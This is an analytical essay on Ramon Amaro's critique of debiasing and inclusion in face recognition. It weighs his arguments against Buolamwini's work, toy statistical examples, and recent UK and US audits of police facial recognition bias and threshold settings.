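# Ramon Amaro's critique of debiasing, inclusion and representation in AI ethics

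## Which remedies does Amaro criticise, and what prompted the criticism?

Ramon Amaro is an engineer and philosopher who writes about race and machine learning, in which computers find patterns in example data and apply them to new cases. Some machine learning systems work worse for Black people than for white people. The usual response is debiasing, in which engineers change the data, the model or its settings so that errors or outcomes differ less between groups. Campaigners also ask for inclusion, which means bringing people a system has left out into its training data or the teams that build it. A related demand is better representation, meaning a fairer depiction of a group in data, images or categories. Amaro argues that these remedies leave in place a racial logic, a habit of ranking people by type with whiteness as the norm, and that they may draw Black people further into the systems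 that rank them.

Amaro's argument in *As if* (2019) starts from the Aspire Mirror, a device that Joy Buolamwini built as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. The mirror was meant to show viewers an image, such as a lion or a quotation, on top of their own reflection. In *Aspire Mirror*, Buolamwini lists a half-silvered mirror, a monitor and a webcam among the parts, and hopes that the images will make people think about ideals such as humility and harmony. To keep the image on a moving face, the mirror needed software that could find and follow faces, so Buolamwini used a ready-made package, Beyond Reality Face NXT.

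Buolamwini recalls on Google Arts & Culture that the face-tracking software had trouble with her dark skin and could not follow her face consistently. One night she came back from a party with a white Halloween mask and put it on as a last resort, and the mirror showed her as a lion. Amaro dates the mirror to 2016 and says that it could not detect her. This is a stronger claim than Buolamwini's, and the difference matters because Amaro later bases a good deal of his argument on the idea of being undetectable.

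This had happened to Buolamwini before. In a 2016 TEDx talk, she described an undergraduate project at Georgia Tech in which a robot that was meant to play peek-a-boo could not detect her, so she used her roommate's face to finish the assignment. Later, at a start-up in Hong Kong, another robot worked on everyone in the tour group except her. The developers there had used the same generic software.

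Buolamwini's explanation was mostly about data. If a training set has too few kinds of face, a face far from its norm will be harder to detect. In *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias*, she adds that developers often train these systems on images of mainly light-skinned men. But she also blamed the people who write the code, and used the term "coded gaze" for both problems. In the talk, this is her term for algorithmic bias. *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin* ties it to designers' priorities and prejudices, conscious or not, and her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), extends it to discrimination and other harms in algorithmic systems generally. Amaro quotes the remedy given on the mirror's website, "Let's code with a universal gaze."

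### How a face detector learns, and how it fails

Face detection means finding that an image contains a face. In Buolamwini's lay account of the training, which is accurate as far as it goes, developers show the computer many pictures labelled "face" or "not a face", and it adjusts itself until it can label new ones. A typical detector then slides a window across the camera image and scores each patch on how much it resembles the training faces. If a patch scores above a set threshold, the detector reports a face.

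According to Amaro, once a face has been detected, the tracking software Beyond Reality Face NXT marks 68 feature points around the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, and uses them to estimate the head's position, rotation and scale. It does this with an active shape model, a method developed by the computer vision researchers Timothy Cootes, Christopher Taylor and their colleagues.

In the standard version of the method, people first mark the same points by hand on every training photograph: the corner of the left eye, the middle of the lower lip, and so on. With 68 points, each face becomes a list of 136 numbers, two coordinates per point. The program shifts, turns and resizes these outlines until they line up, and takes their average. Then it works out the main ways in which the training faces differ from that average. One might be a longer jaw, another a wider mouth. It can now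 describe any face approximately as

x ≈ x̄ + Pb

where x is the list of coordinates, x̄ is the average shape, the columns of P are the main directions of variation, and b holds one number per direction for how far this face goes along it. Developers put a limit on each number in b, commonly three standard deviations of what the training faces showed.

The program first lays the average shape over the face in a new image. It searches around each point for the pattern of light and dark that the point had in the training photographs, and moves the point there. It then pulls the whole outline back to the nearest shape that the limits permit, and repeats both steps until the points settle. The limits stop the program from mistaking a collar for a chin, and let it correctly place a mouth half covered by a hand.

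This design can fail on faces that differ from the training faces. If a nose or jaw lies outside the training range, the program moves its points back towards the average. If the local patterns of light and dark come from pale faces in good light, the search may find no match on a dark face in front of a cheap webcam, where lip and cheek differ less in brightness. In the earlier scoring step, a patch that looks unlike the training faces may likewise never reach the threshold.

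Which of these happened in the Aspire Mirror is not clear. Tastenkunst, the company behind the software, keeps the full list of its algorithms secret, as Amaro acknowledges, and neither Amaro nor Buolamwini gives figures for the photographs on which it trained this particular package. Amaro writes that common detection libraries tend to miss faces in poor light and then restates this, with an "in other words", as the claim that they train mainly on white subjects. Those are two different causes. The mask cannot tell them apart, because a bright white surface with dark eyeholes would help under either. (A plastic mask is also a long way from any normal training face, which suggests that contrast was doing some of the work.)

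Still, the causes overlap, since software trained on plenty of dark faces in bad light would learn what such faces look like. There is also good evidence that face datasets of the period were heavily skewed toward lighter skin. According to an extract from Buolamwini's book at MIT Sloan, more than 80% of the people in IJB-A, a US government dataset, had lighter skin, even though its makers wanted the widest geographic diversity of any face dataset. So Buolamwini's diagnosis is probably right about the field, and plausible but unproven about the mirror.

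### Detection is not identification

The mirror did not identify the person looking into it. Face identification is a further step, in which a system compares a detected face with stored faces to determine whose it is. Typically the software turns the face into a list of numbers, measures how similar that list is to each stored one, and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

Amaro does not separate detecting a face from identifying one. He moves from the mirror to a 2018 trial in which London's Metropolitan Police scanned Christmas shoppers and compared them with images of suspects, and he uses the phrase "facial detection" for both. The two are linked, because the police system had to detect faces before it could compare them, but their errors differ. A system that fails to detect a face overlooks someone who is there, but identification can also flag the wrong person, who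 may then have to explain to an officer that she is not the suspect. A Black person might want fewer false matches without wanting the camera to find more faces. An argument about the harm of going unseen therefore needs further steps before it applies to police cameras.

### The remedies

Wider datasets are the remedy closest to Buolamwini's diagnosis. In her TEDx talk, she calls for "full-spectrum" training sets and imagines a "Selfies for Inclusion" campaign in which people send in photos of their faces to help developers. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, states the underlying principle that training data should represent the population on which the system will run. In an active shape model, new faces would directly shift the average and widen the permitted variation around it.

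Engineers can also leave the data alone and adjust the model or its threshold. Suppose a detector finds 98 of 100 faces in one group and 80 of 100 in another. Lowering the threshold might raise these figures to 99 and 92, shrinking the gap from 18 points to 7. But the detector will also report more faces where there are none, such as in the folds of a curtain. In a mirror, that is a nuisance. In police identification, a lower threshold for matches means that the system wrongly matches more people to suspects. A separate threshold for each group would avoid some of these errors, but the system would first have to classify each person by group. That is close to absurd for a face detector, which would have to classify the skin colour of a face before detecting the face.

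To say whether any such repair has worked, engineers need a definition of fairness. For the mirror, the natural one is equal detection rates:

P(detected | face, group A) = P(detected | face, group B)

The formula requires the system to be equally likely to detect a face in front of the camera whether it comes from group A or group B. The detector in the example fails this test at both thresholds, though less badly at the lower one. The formula is quite narrow. A detector that misses 40% of the faces in each group satisfies it. It does not cover false alarms or anything that happens after detection, and somebody has to sort people into A and B before anyone can check it.

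The last remedy is to make the teams that build AI more diverse. Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that a lack of diversity in the field is one source of harm and bias in AI, and in her TEDx talk she asked for teams whose members can check each other's blind spots. If such a team had written the software behind the peek-a-boo robot, it might well have noticed the problem before a start-up in Hong Kong used the same software.

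Buolamwini never offered these as purely technical repairs. In the talk, she says that "why we code matters" along with who codes and how, and she objects to police departments searching face databases without regulation. She later audited facial analysis systems, as MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* describes. More recently, *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, an interview on the business podcast Masters of Scale, covers why fixing AI takes more than diverse teams and how more accurate AI can still do harm. Amaro criticises Buolamwini's early position, as presented on the mirror's website, and the criticism fits that position better than it fits her later work. It also fits some of the remedies better than others. *As if* covers training data, coders and the wish for a universal gaze, but not threshold changes, which come under the wider complaint about technical solutions in Amaro's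 thesis.

### Where Amaro comes from

Amaro came to this subject through engineering. The Dutch Art Institute's profile *Ramon Amaro* lists degrees in mechanical engineering, sociology and the philosophy of technology. His first job was as a quality design engineer at General Motors, and he then worked on energy policy at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In a Design Academy Eindhoven interview, *Meet DAE's new Creative Director* (2025), Amaro recalls that General Motors gave him technical problems to solve, often without considering the people on the factory floor. Much of his later criticism of machine learning also concerns technical problem-solving that overlooks people.

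Amaro then taught at Goldsmiths and University College London before taking a research and curatorial post in digital culture at the Nieuwe Instituut, a museum in Rotterdam. According to Dezeen's *Dr Ramon Amaro* page, he became creative director of Design Academy Eindhoven on 1 September 2025. Design Academy Eindhoven (2026) announced on 2 February that he had stepped down with immediate effect. He is now most likely digital ethics consulting manager at the technology consultancy Sopra Steria in the UK, the post listed on KABK's *Ramon Amaro*, an undated staff page of the Royal Academy of Art in The Hague.

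Amaro makes the argument in three texts: a doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths, *Machine Learning, Sociogeny, and the Substance of Race* (Amaro, 2018); the 2019 essay on the mirror; and *The Black Technical Object*, the book that grew out of the thesis. The book appeared in 2022, though the academies in Eindhoven and The Hague both date it 2023.

Amaro's thesis also discusses cases other than the mirror, including a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. Google searches for Black-sounding names often brought up advertisements hinting at a criminal record, even for people the police had never arrested. Searches for white-sounding names did not, even for people who had a record. This is nearly the reverse of the mirror case, because the system registered these people and attached suspicion to them. Amaro objects that institutions usually describe such cases as "algorithmic error or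 computational inefficiency", which encourages more spending on technical solutions and directs attention to the algorithm or its engineer, and away from how the wider society produces race.

Amaro accepts that the errors matter. *As if* treats the lack of diversity in computing's institutions and algorithms as an urgent problem. It also grants that Buolamwini's remedy might widen what machines can perceive and bring excluded people into technical life. Amaro and Buolamwini hardly disagree about the engineering, since more varied faces in the training set would probably have given Buolamwini her lion without the mask. Amaro's objection is that the remedy leaves in place the assumption that a person must be coherent and detectable to a machine to have any relation with it.

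## Why does Amaro say that inclusion leaves racial logic in place?

Amaro never sets his argument out in steps, and *As if* moves between computer vision, colonial psychiatry and the history of statistics, sometimes within a paragraph. Put in order, the argument comes to something like this:

1. Machine perception makes the world coherent by reducing its variation to a norm.
2. That norm has a racial history, in which whiteness became the standard.
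3. Inclusion adds the excluded person as a deviation from the norm and leaves the norm's authority intact.
4. Inclusion therefore disrupts the system only on the surface, and requires Black people to become legible on terms they did not set.

The argument depends mostly on 3, because a reader can accept that statistics has an ugly past and still think that more varied photographs would have fixed the mirror.

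### Coherence by reduction

Amaro draws on vision science for his account of perception. The light that reaches a camera from an object keeps changing, as when a shadow crosses the object or a hand gets in the way. Amaro quotes the vision scientist Christopher Tyler on how such cues conflict even when the object stays the same. A flat image also fits many solid shapes, so the software has to make assumptions about the world to choose between them. Amaro concludes that a machine can see coherently only if it first reduces the possibilities to "a set of pre-existing conditions".

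This description of computer vision is accurate, but it is equally true of human sight, as Amaro says himself, so reduction alone can't be what is wrong. The problem is that he uses "coherence" both for piecing together one object from patchy evidence and for fitting people into uniform categories such as race or gender. Software can ignore a shadow on a cheek, which is coherence in the first sense, without ignoring anything about the person.

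In the mirror's software, though, the limits that help the active shape model cope with clutter also pull unusual faces towards its average, so "reducing variation to a norm" is close to a literal description of what the model does.

### Where the norm comes from

Amaro traces the norm to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer and statistician. Astronomers who measured a star's position many times got slightly different answers, so they took the average as their best estimate of its true position. Quetelet averaged people in the same way, even though a group of soldiers, for example, has no single true chest size to estimate. With his "average man", he treated the mean as something real in its own right.

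In *The Taming of Chance* (1990), which Amaro quotes at length, the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that this gave Europeans a new way to define a race, by physical and moral measurements "summed up in the average man of that race". Hacking calls this half of the beginning of eugenics. The other half was the idea that governments could use policy to preserve or change a race's averages.

Hacking's wording gives each race an average man of its own. It does not set one race's average over the others, which is what Amaro needs. In his thesis, Amaro finds the ranking in older sources, above all the Great Chain of Being, a medieval ordering that ran from God down through angels, kings and commoners to animals and plants. Following the sociologist Tukufu Zuberi, he argues that when the chain lost its authority, scientists took over the work of justifying the order. On this account the ranking came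 first, and statistics later gave it numbers. (Amaro is careless with some details. He credits the term "average man" to the mathematician Gauss, when it was Quetelet's. He also has Quetelet thinking in terms of natural selection, though Quetelet's main book on the average man came out in 1835, 24 years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Neither slip does the argument much damage.)

People disputed such generalisations from the start. The thesis describes how Baron de Keverberg, a Dutch official, objected that the population of the Netherlands was too varied for Quetelet to estimate using a single law. His objection resembles Buolamwini's complaint about training sets, and one obvious answer to it is to count more kinds of people.

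Three later thinkers help Amaro explain how a racial ranking can persist after scientists have stopped defending it. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, used the term sociogeny for how society produces race and makes racialised people feel inferior. He traced that feeling to colonial society rather than to biology. Amaro draws on Fanon, through the film theorist Kara Keeling, for the idea that colonial society defined blackness by contrast with whiteness. If so, the ranking has been part of the category "Black" from the start, rather than being added later to a neutral description.

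Amaro takes the idea of the "substance of race" from the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who builds on Judith Butler's account of gender. On this view, people arrange separate attributes into a consistent set, and the consistency makes the attributes seem to have an underlying cause. Race then seems to explain the features people used to construct it, such as skin colour, hair and the shape of the nose. In Amaro's summary, Wynter adds that Western culture also ranks people by their distance from its normal model in other respects, judging the poor against the middle classes and women against men.

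The American philosopher Lewis Gordon uses the term "white prototypicality" for treating whiteness as the standard human type from which others deviate. This idea is missing from the passage on Quetelet. Hacking describes many average men, one per race, whereas Gordon describes a single white prototype. Amaro applies Gordon's idea to face detection, where he says the white phenotype becomes the prototype for measuring everyone else.

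The evidence is weaker when Amaro applies the argument to an actual machine, because he only infers what the mirror's software was trained on. Gordon's idea is about a culture, so nobody can use it to work out what was in the training set.

Another objection is that a method's origin does not determine how people use it now. Researchers also use statistics to expose discrimination. Latanya Sweeney, whose study of online advertisements Amaro relies on, found her evidence by comparing results for two groups of names. If the history of statistics tainted every use of it, it would taint her result too.

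Amaro has a decent answer to this, though it is scattered across his texts. In his thesis, he suggests that racism in machine learning "might not be a problem of mathematics" and may be a symptom of an exclusion much older than the technology. He says algorithms mediate the lived experience of race but do not produce it. In *Threshold Value* (2020), an essay about data in universities, he also denies that modelling an institution with data is always directly related to racial segregation. On this reading, the history is a reason to check whether a bank or a police force that sorts people by their distance from a norm is doing what racial sorting used to do.

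Amaro does not always keep to this position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on statistics and colonialism, he proposes that readers consider machine learning research "already an act of colonial thought". In *Threshold Value*, he sees "eugenic undertones" in a 1985 learning program by the computer scientist John Holland, because its weaker rules lost influence while stronger ones survived. But the rules in a program are not people, so dropping a bad one harms nobody. Only his milder position is worth defending, and it requires evidence about each system.

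### What inclusion does to an average

In the central passage of *As if*, Amaro writes that merely adding a different object to a system that already has a white prototype causes only superficial disruption. The white object "remains whole", while the new one looks "alienated, fragmented, and lacking in comparison". He kept the passage almost unchanged in *The Black Technical Object*.

A toy example shows how far this holds. Suppose a program measures one feature of the face on an arbitrary scale. Ninety people in group A measure 10 and ten people in group B measure 20. The mean is

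(90 × 10 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 11

so group A lies 1 away from the norm and group B lies 9 away. Developers then try to include more of group B.

| People in the training set | Mean | Distance of group A | Distance of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 from A, 10 from B | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 90 from A, 20 from B | 11.8 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

In the original set the standard deviation is 3, so group B is three standard deviations from the mean. That is the usual limit in an active shape model, and a member of group B with a slightly more unusual face would fall outside it. In the balanced set the standard deviation is 5, and everyone is one standard deviation from the mean.

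Doubling the number of people from group B hardly helps them. If this is what Amaro means by "merely" including someone, he is right. But full balance moves the norm from 11 to 15, so group A now deviates from it as much as group B does, and the white object has not remained whole. It would have remained whole only if the developers had fixed the standard at 10 in advance and kept it there no matter who joined, in which case group B would always be 10 away. When the program computes the standard as an average of its data, the standard changes with the mix of people included.

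The claim about the norm's authority still holds, because the program still scores everyone by distance from a norm, and nobody in either group chose the feature or agreed that being far from the average should count against them. The balanced norm does not describe anyone, since no one measures 15. If the program rejected every face more than 4 units from the mean, it would now treat the two groups equally by rejecting all hundred people.

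Amaro quotes the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, who argues that how far people depart from a norm often determines their position in later rankings. A low credit score, for example, may limit where someone can rent a flat. Balancing the groups would not help a person in either group who was far from the norm.

But this objection applies to norms in general. If racial logic means ranking people by type with whiteness as the standard, the balanced program no longer does that, at least for this one feature. The arithmetic of averages therefore doesn't establish Amaro's claim that inclusion leaves racial logic in place. He needs something else, such as evidence that the norm was fixed in advance or that institutions use the scores in a racial way.

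The example is also old-fashioned, because modern networks need not rely on one average type. A neural network adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on its training examples, and it can learn several different patterns that all count as a face. In the toy example, it could in effect keep one centre at 10 and another at 20. Everyone would then be at distance 0 from a centre, and the training data would not need to record which group anyone belonged to.

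In his thesis, Amaro acknowledges that neural networks interpret visual patterns better than linear models do. He argues, however, that they depend on differential calculus, which approximates curves by straight lines, and that Leibniz devised calculus while believing that all differences belong to one divinely arranged harmony. This argument is weak because many short straight lines can follow a curve of almost any shape, and Leibniz's theology does not put an average face into the network.

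*Threshold Value* contains the material for a better argument. There, Amaro describes a threshold as a line that separates the data of interest from "Othered data", which analysts consider inconsequential to their problem. A network with no average face still needs such a line, since somebody chooses the labels it learns and the score at which it reports a face. It therefore has a norm in the sense of a standard that people must meet. This supports a modified version of the claim that machines perceive through norms, but it does not show that the standard is white.

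### Good images and other people's terms

To explain why better representation is not enough, Amaro draws on the American critic bell hooks. In *Black Looks* (1992), hooks urged Black people to move beyond arguing about good and bad imagery. A supposedly good image, she wrote, is often just a reaction against a white stereotype, so the stereotype still determines what the image is about. She also complained that Black people were now making and selling stereotyped images themselves. She saw the issue as one of standpoint and rejected framing it as "us" against "them".

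Amaro applies this to face detection. Once the software can detect a Black person, that person has gained a place in the system by meeting requirements they had no say in. He worries that making Black people compatible with computer vision will further reduce what their lives could be.

The white mask is the clearest example of having to meet someone else's terms, and better training data would have made it unnecessary. White users did not set the terms of face detection either. If Gordon is right, Black users are in a different position because the people who set the terms had a white person in mind. That difference is real, but more varied data and a more varied team would both reduce it.

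The appeal to standpoint, meaning who is looking and from where, also helps Buolamwini as much as Amaro. She made a similar point when she wrote that whoever codes a system embeds their views in it. A different team would bring at least a somewhat different standpoint, though hooks's remark about Black image-makers suggests it might not be different enough. So hooks gives Amaro a good argument against people who only want better pictures, but a much less clear one against people who want someone else to build the system.

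### A model with no dataset to repair

In *Threshold Value*, Amaro discusses a famous model that has no skewed dataset to correct, which challenges the idea that the right data would settle the matter.

In *Models of Segregation* (1969), the economist Thomas Schelling placed 35 pluses and 35 zeros in a line in random order. The two signs could stand for Black and white residents. Each resident was content if at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, shared their colour. Discontented residents, 24 of the 70 at the start, moved to the nearest place that met this condition. After two rounds of moves, the line had settled into six blocks of alternating colour, averaging about twelve residents each, and thirty residents had no one of the other colour within four houses. Residents had wanted only to avoid being outnumbered, but on average their neighbours of the same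 colour outnumbered the others by more than five to one.

Amaro objects that Schelling's model makes racial division look innate. He quotes Matthew Fuller and Graham Harwood, who write about software culture and call race in this model an "ideological given". Every resident must be one colour or the other, and nothing in the model explains why colour matters to them. In Amaro's view, the word "contentment" also makes a racial preference sound neutral. Adding people would not fix these problems, since the two groups are already equal in number, as in the balanced toy example.

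Amaro's account of Schelling's model is unreliable in places. He says that residents respond to their neighbours' sex and income as well as their race. Schelling mentions sex and income in an opening list of the ways people become separated, but the residents in his model respond only to colour. Amaro also reports that the line BBBWBWWW rearranges itself into BWBWBWBW, the most thoroughly mixed line possible. Schelling notes that an alternating line would also satisfy everyone, but the moves in his example produced blocks.

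Amaro is largely right on the main point. Schelling writes that skin colour is not really twofold, but that "by convention the distinction is twofold", even in the US census. So he did recognise the category as a convention, contrary to Fuller and Harwood's claim that he saw no need to equivocate about it, and then built it into his model. He also says that the same model would work for boys and girls, or for officers and enlisted men. A model that general leaves out what was particular to race in America, including the power of white people to keep Black people out of a neighbourhood.

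In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling acknowledges that he omits two main processes, organised discrimination and economic separation. He denies that they matter less than his own subject, which he accepts might rank third. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful, but writes in *The Schelling Model* (2012) that it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it. Amaro's criticism is therefore rather unfair to Schelling, but fairer to anyone who uses the model to explain segregation in American cities.

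The example shows that race can organise a model whose numbers are perfectly balanced, because the designer wrote the category in. But Schelling's residents learn nothing from data, and a face detector like the mirror's needs only the categories "face" and "not a face", not a racial one. The comparison fits an audit of the detector better, since auditors often compare groups defined by a convention much like the census's. Without some such division, though, auditors could not show that the detector was failing Black people.

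## Does better recognition protect Black people or expose them further?

Capture means making a person available to a system that can detect, sort and act on them, for example when police cameras check passers-by against a list of wanted people. Amaro writes that face detection becomes an "operative reduction of life chances" in settings such as police surveillance.

Amaro supports this with two sets of police figures. At London's Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival with Caribbean roots, the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged 102 people as possible suspects in 2016 and 2017. In South Wales, 2,451 of 2,685 reported matches (91%) were false. The share of all scanned faces that were wrongly flagged was lower, because most people who pass a camera never trigger an alert. Both sets of figures are now old, and Amaro doesn't break either down by race.

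Later testing suggests that race did matter. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a newer version of the Met's software. It found no significant racial difference in false matches at a match threshold of 0.6 or above, but Computer Weekly reports that at 0.58 and 0.56 the software wrongly matched more Black people than Asian or white people. The Met's ten trials between 2016 and 2019 used a lower threshold of 0.55, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. They probably had the same bias, though a test of newer software can't show how large it was.

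### Exposure and error

"Extending capture" could mean that police search more Black people's faces or wrongly flag more Black people. To see the difference, suppose 2,000 Black people walk past a camera whose detector finds 70% of their faces before correction and 95% after.

| Situation | Faces searched | False-match rate | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1,400 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 |
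| Better detection only | 1,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Better detection and better matching | 1,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.19 |
| The same improved system, ten times as many passers-by | 19,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |

Better detection alone exposes 500 more people to a search and produces more false alerts. If correction also cuts the false-match rate by more than about 26%, there are fewer false alerts than before, although the 500 extra people still go through the search.

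The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that organisations may use a system more widely as it becomes more accurate, so a better system can produce more errors in total. In the last row, a tenfold improvement and a tenfold expansion leave more false alerts than before.

### What correction has achieved

The best-known evidence that correction works is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each face by skin type. They then tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5%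 and IBM's 34.7%.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test on the same photographs, carried out in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5%, 4.1% and 17.0% respectively. Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had left out, scored 31.4% and 22.5%. This was no controlled experiment, and the companies knew which benchmark they had failed, so they may have tuned their programs to it. Still, publicity seems to have got results within months. (A program with a perfect score would still sort every face into one of two genders, and Amaro objects to that kind of category as well as to the errors.)

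Guessing gender is a different task from matching faces. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the largest tests of matching. In 2019 it found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often differed by less than a factor of 3.

The gap in error rates has not closed. For NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, testers set each program's threshold to give about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall, then compared photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Among the ten best programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The top program wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, against once in 15,000 for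 Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

Ratios between such small groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one leading company puts the racial difference in practice at about 1.5 times. Overall, errors have roughly halved every two years. Some developers also narrowed the gap between groups from 2018 to 2026, while others let it widen.

These results make the Aspire Mirror a poor guide to police systems. The mirror failed to detect Buolamwini's face, whereas a matching program that has learned from too few Black faces may have trouble telling Black people apart, and so match one to another. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from training data, but its direction is clear enough. Being poorly represented in the training set gives no protection to someone whose custody photograph the police already hold, and makes her more likely to be suspected of something another person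 did.

### The dispute over the threshold

The clearest British evidence concerns retrospective facial recognition, in which officers search a photograph of an unknown person against the Police National Database, which has more than 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test that the Home Office commissioned, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, plus about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. Researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

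| Threshold | Person found: Black | Person found: white | False match: Black | False match: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At the 0.80 setting, the software found almost everyone it should have, but it returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the collection. Nearly all of these false matches came from searches for Black women, where the rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The strictest setting removed the false matches but missed more people, especially Black people. In this test, 0.85 seems to be a good trade-off. However, the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred still from a shop camera may need a different setting.

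Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. Those percentages include both true and false matches, so they don't show how many real suspects the police lost.

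The police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, saying it was meant to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm" and that forces had received fresh training and guidance. The data regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only late in 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

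This episode counts against the idea that correcting bias always extends capture. The police abandoned the less biased setting because it gave them fewer people to look at. Nobody had applied the ordinary remedy of updating the software, either. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that it dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. A replacement was due in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now promises one "without bias" from 2027.

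The police rely on human checks in the meantime, and these have been patchy. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an official inspection in which some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further enquiries. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that after a mistaken match, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

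### When the match is correct

Amaro's worry fits live facial recognition better, where cameras scan people in the street. POST, Parliament's science office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using it by March 2026. Essex Police asked Cambridge academics to test its system by having 188 actors walk past working camera vans. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist, and were significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. One suggested cause is that the developers had overtrained the software on Black faces, so inclusion may have gone too far in this case.

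The system recognised Black people better, so a Black person on the Essex watchlist was more exposed. Whether that is an injustice depends partly on who is on the list and why. The public benefits when the police catch a wanted rapist of any colour. But two equally wanted people should face the same chance of arrest, and in Essex they did not. False matches were rare. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, though only a quarter of the sample was. If the errors were random, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Essex paused the cameras and later said it was confident it could start again.

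Exposure also depends on whom officers choose to scan. South Wales officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for a match on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) gives figures, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, for 271 people scanned this way in 2025, two of them under ten years old. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would leave that imbalance in place.

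The National Physical Laboratory found something similar when it reweighted its results to imitate police work. Black people made up about 10% of arrests among the three ethnic groups in the test. When the searches followed that pattern, Black people still made up 25% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70, compared with 49% when each group was searched for equally often. The laboratory concluded that who police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

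Police are back at Notting Hill Carnival with facial recognition. According to the Home Office, they used it there in 2026 to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification rules. These were correct matches, unlike the 102 that Amaro cites. The Home Office announcement also sets out plans for a watchdog, compulsory bias testing and a law limiting use to places where officers believe wanted people could be. It follows an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans. The home secretary had already announced a large increase in vans in January 2026, while the biased software was still searching the national database, so the government did not wait for fairer software before planning the expansion. Fairness testing may still help it win support for the expansion.

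### Who still argues for inclusion?

The programmer Nabil Hassein made a case against inclusion before Amaro did. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), he argued that those who control facial recognition on any serious scale are mostly agencies that oppress Black people, so Black people have no reason to help those agencies recognize their faces. This argument is simpler than Amaro's argument about norms, and would hold even if the software had no racial history. Its weakness is that police still act on the matches that inaccurate software produces.

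Buolamwini also moved towards limiting how facial analysis is used. In December 2018, two months before *As if* came out, her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, helped launch the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to keep the technology out of lethal weapons and secret government surveillance. In 2019 she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of it. By then her position was much closer to Amaro's than his essay suggests.

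The sociologist Ruha Benjamin's position on this question is closer to Amaro's than to Buolamwini's in 2016. She is not an advocate of inclusion, though *Race After Technology* (2019) can give that impression because it documents so many systems that fail Black people. One chapter's title is a question about whether visibility is a trap, and another chapter criticises technical fixes that companies present as acts of kindness.

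Fairness researchers have criticised their own methods too. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues argued that their field too often treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when institutions and social relations produce it. They still supported measuring race, but asked researchers to say which aspect they are measuring, such as how people identify themselves or how others see them, and why. The audits above show the need for this, because a result on one measure may not carry over to another. *Gender Shades* sorted faces by skin type, NIST mostly uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and the National Physical Laboratory used people's self-reported ethnicity.

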